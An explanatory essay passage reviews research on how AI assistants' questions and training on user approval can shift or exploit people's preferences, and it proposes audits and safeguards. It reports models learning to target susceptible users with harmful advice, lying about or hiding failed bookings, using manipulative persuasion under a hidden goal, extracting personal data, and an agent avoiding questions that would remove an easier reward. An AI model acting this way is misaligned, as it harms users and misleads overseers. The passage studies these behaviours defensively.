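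Showing people a prediction can also change their answers. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013) reports three laboratory experiments on *anchoring*, the tendency of people's judgements to move towards a number they have just seen. In two of them, people rated television programmes after seeing a recommender system's prediction. People's ratings shifted in proportion to how far the prediction had been distorted.

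An assistant creates the same risk when it includes its guess in a question. Suppose a traveller would rate a hotel 3 out of 5, but the assistant first says that it expects a 5. If the traveller's answer moves a quarter of the way towards that guess, it becomes 3.5. The guess then seems off by 1.5 points instead of 2, so showing it to the traveller makes it look more accurate.

The evidence that people form preferences while answering is mixed. *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* concludes that the method of asking may greatly affect the risk attitudes people reveal. *Unpacking privacy* cites an experiment in which people valued their personal data significantly differently in an auction than when given a take-it-or-leave-it offer. However, *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting*, a study of how people value different states of health, found little evidence that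 reflection changed their preferences. It suggests that only a minority of people develop their preferences during questioning.

These findings are compatible because two methods can measure the same preference differently, and so produce different answers, without changing it. The results give an assistant good reason to distrust a single answer, but they don't show that ordinary questions usually create the preferences they seem to reveal.

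### Learning whom to please

A system may also learn to influence people because its training rewards the results. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model with eight billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the model talked with the simulated users, received ratings, and became more likely to produce the kinds of reply they had rated highly.

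The conversations involved personal problems, advice about risky choices, political questions and travel bookings. In each setting, some harmful or dishonest replies could earn better ratings than honest ones. The original model rarely gave such replies, except in some conversations about risky choices. It learned to give them within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

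Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated users harder to exploit. In the conversations about personal problems, only 2% of users approved of replies that encouraged a harmful choice. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged their harmful choices, while giving everyone else sound advice. It did so even when the background information didn't describe these users as gullible, as long as something distinguished them from the others.

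A simple calculation shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose 70% of users approve of sound advice, while only the susceptible 2% approve of harmful encouragement, and all of them do. A model that treats everyone alike gets the most approval, 70%, by giving sound advice. A model that can identify the susceptible users can give them harmful encouragement and everyone else sound advice, which raises approval to $0.98\times70+0.02\times100=70.6\%$. The gain is probably too small to justify asking a question to identify them, but the model can use information that users volunteer without having to ask.

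Calculating the value of information wouldn't prevent this manipulation. If the system's objective is approval, a question that identifies susceptible users has positive value because the answer changes what the system should say next. Williams and colleagues didn't test this directly, since they gave their model the relevant background and it didn't have to ask.

The researchers tried two main remedies. The first was to add examples of safe behaviour, up to three-quarters of the training data. This had little effect on the harmful replies but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. The second was to use another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of travelling. When 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, standard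 tests for flattery and toxic language did not distinguish the trained model from the original.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the researchers decided how the simulated users would react. It shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often real users would reward it. Williams and colleagues point to a separate study in which training on feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about facts and code. No one seems to have directly replicated their own experiment with real users. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) may be the closest later work. It is about misaligned behaviour that emerges when language models compete for audiences.

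Information about individual users could make the problem worse. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a system that understands someone's values and weaknesses could persuade them more effectively, or gradually shift their preferences to suit its own objective. The evidence that personalisation makes persuasion more effective is mixed. A Google DeepMind review of earlier experiments describes one in which messages tailored to people's personalities were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only a small effect.

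### Tests of newer models

That review is part of a much larger study of influence on real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, a model from 2025, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either talked with the model or read a set of cards. Both the model and the cards favoured one side. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and chose whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

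In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. On public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique in the first version and 8.8% in the second. Yet both versions changed people's opinions at about the same rate, and both were more effective than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less opinion change, while attacks on opponents were associated with more.

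Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor way to predict influence. A changed opinion doesn't prove manipulation either, because an honest argument can also change someone's mind. The list of techniques didn't include questions containing a false assumption, so this test could miss the kind of question that Chan and colleagues used. The model also used manipulative techniques more often with simulated participants than with real ones, which suggests that tests without people may measure the problem inaccurately.

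Results from one situation may not generalize to another. Akbulut and colleagues found large differences between topics and countries, with the strongest effects in finance and the weakest in health. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ran 13,590 scenarios with six leading models in six settings, from negotiations to work with software tools. They ranked the models in each setting by how often each one manipulated. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.055, so a model that manipulated often in one setting was hardly more likely than the others to do so in another. Developers who want to know whether an assistant's clarifying questions are manipulative will have to test those questions directly.

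### Questions that collect too much

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots they had instructed to collect personal data. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, one for each combination of three language models and four sets of instructions. The instructions were to simply hold a conversation, to ask for personal details directly, to ask after providing something useful, or to ask while showing sympathy and sharing stories about other people.

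All three data-collecting strategies drew out significantly more personal information than ordinary conversation. More than 90% of people who talked to these chatbots revealed some personal data, compared with 24% of those shown a form that offered a more personal conversation in return for their details. The direct and useful chatbots collected the most, but people often found their questions intrusive. One participant who wanted advice about changing jobs expected questions about skills, but the chatbot asked for a name and age.

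The sympathetic chatbots collected less personal data, but people trusted them as much as the ordinary ones and rarely reported giving them false answers. The researchers confirmed false details in 40 conversations, including 33 with the direct or useful chatbots and four with the sympathetic ones. All three kinds asked for personal data about equally often, so the difference probably came from how they asked.

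This experiment gives the most direct evidence about questions, because the chatbots generated their own in conversation with real people. It shows that a chatbot given a simple instruction can collect personal data effectively, but not that ordinary assistants do so by default. The study also didn't use a formula for choosing questions.

Even so, the job-seeker example suggests how such a formula could go wrong. Asking the person's age may provide several bits of information, even if the answer wouldn't change the advice. Value of information can discourage such questions, provided the objective covers only the task the person requested.

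### Questions a system avoids

None of these experiments directly tests whether a system avoids questions whose answers would be unwelcome. The closest example is the booking task of Williams and colleagues, in which the tool failed without the user seeing the error. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the failure. Besides lying or discouraging the trip, the model sometimes learned to continue as if nothing had happened and ask for more details. It used a question to avoid giving bad news, which is different from avoiding a question to prevent a refusal. In the theoretical work of Armstrong and colleagues, a simple learning agent did avoid asking when it knew that the answer would remove its easier reward.

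A developer could test for selective asking by comparing tasks where a question is equally valuable but the chance of an unwelcome answer differs. The tasks could resemble the earlier archive example, with deletion worth 10 if nobody needs the archive and −20 if somebody does. The evidence would give a 90% chance that nobody needs it in one set of tasks and a 20% chance in the other. The manager would always know the answer.

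| Chance that deletion is right | Best result without asking | Result after asking | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Delete: 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 20% | Keep: 0 | 2 | 2 |

An assistant that uses the value of information to decide when to ask should ask equally often in both sets. If it usually asks when approval is likely but deletes the archive without asking when refusal is likely, it is avoiding unwelcome answers. This test is an inference from the theory, and it would work only if the developer checked that the assistant had understood the evidence.

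### Safeguards and their evidence

Neutral wording has the best experimental support. Chan and colleagues' results suggest that an assistant shouldn't build unconfirmed details into a question or confirm an answer that it can't check. The anchoring experiments suggest that it should ask for an opinion before showing its own guess. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' unexpected result shows that developers need to test wording that seems neutral to them. Correcting the answers afterwards is much less promising than neutral wording. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* found serious problems with an algorithm that adjusted biased ratings, probably because anchoring affects different people and items differently.

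The evidence for randomising the order of questions is weaker. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), a language model answered a media survey as 1,144 simulated people. Randomising the order reduced the average error, measured against a survey of real people, from 16.8 to 14.8 percentage points. But it didn't reverse any of the biases, and simulated people may not respond to order as real ones do. Randomisation can't remove the effect of order on an individual, who still answers in one order. It also conflicts with adaptive selection, although an adaptive system could randomise the order of the options within each question.

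Developers could also audit a system by giving some users questions it chose and others random ones, then asking everyone the same neutral question about what they want. A difference between the groups would show that the choice of questions had affected people's stated preferences. None of the manipulation experiments tests such an audit, and the results of Williams and colleagues suggest that it could easily miss manipulation that affects only a small group of users.

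Suppose 60% of travellers want direct flights after random questions, and the system's chosen questions change the minds of another 2%, raising the share to 62%. A developer would need more than 9,000 people answering each set of questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the affected travellers made up 20% of an identifiable group, such as first-time users, about 80 people from that group per set would be enough. Asking the system to explain its questions would be a poor substitute for this comparison. The models that Williams and colleagues trained almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

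Limits on personal data would address excessive collection directly and might make susceptible people harder to identify. Zhan and colleagues recommend detecting sensitive details before people send them and warning people about what a chatbot is collecting, but they didn't test either measure. Warnings alone may not be enough, because many of their participants disclosed information even when they thought the chatbot was asking for too much. Limits also have a weakness, because the model in the feedback experiment could target people using whatever differences remained in their background information.

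The same experiment supports not rewarding later agreement, because the harmful behaviour mostly appeared after training on approval, and remedies that left this reward in place were only partly successful. Deng and colleagues' training method instead bases its reward on a goal fixed before the conversation starts, so the model can't earn more by changing that goal. With real users, developers would need some other record of what the person wanted beforehand. Changing the reward also wouldn't protect against instructions from whoever deploys the system, because Gemini 3 Pro sometimes used manipulative techniques when it had only a hidden goal to promote.
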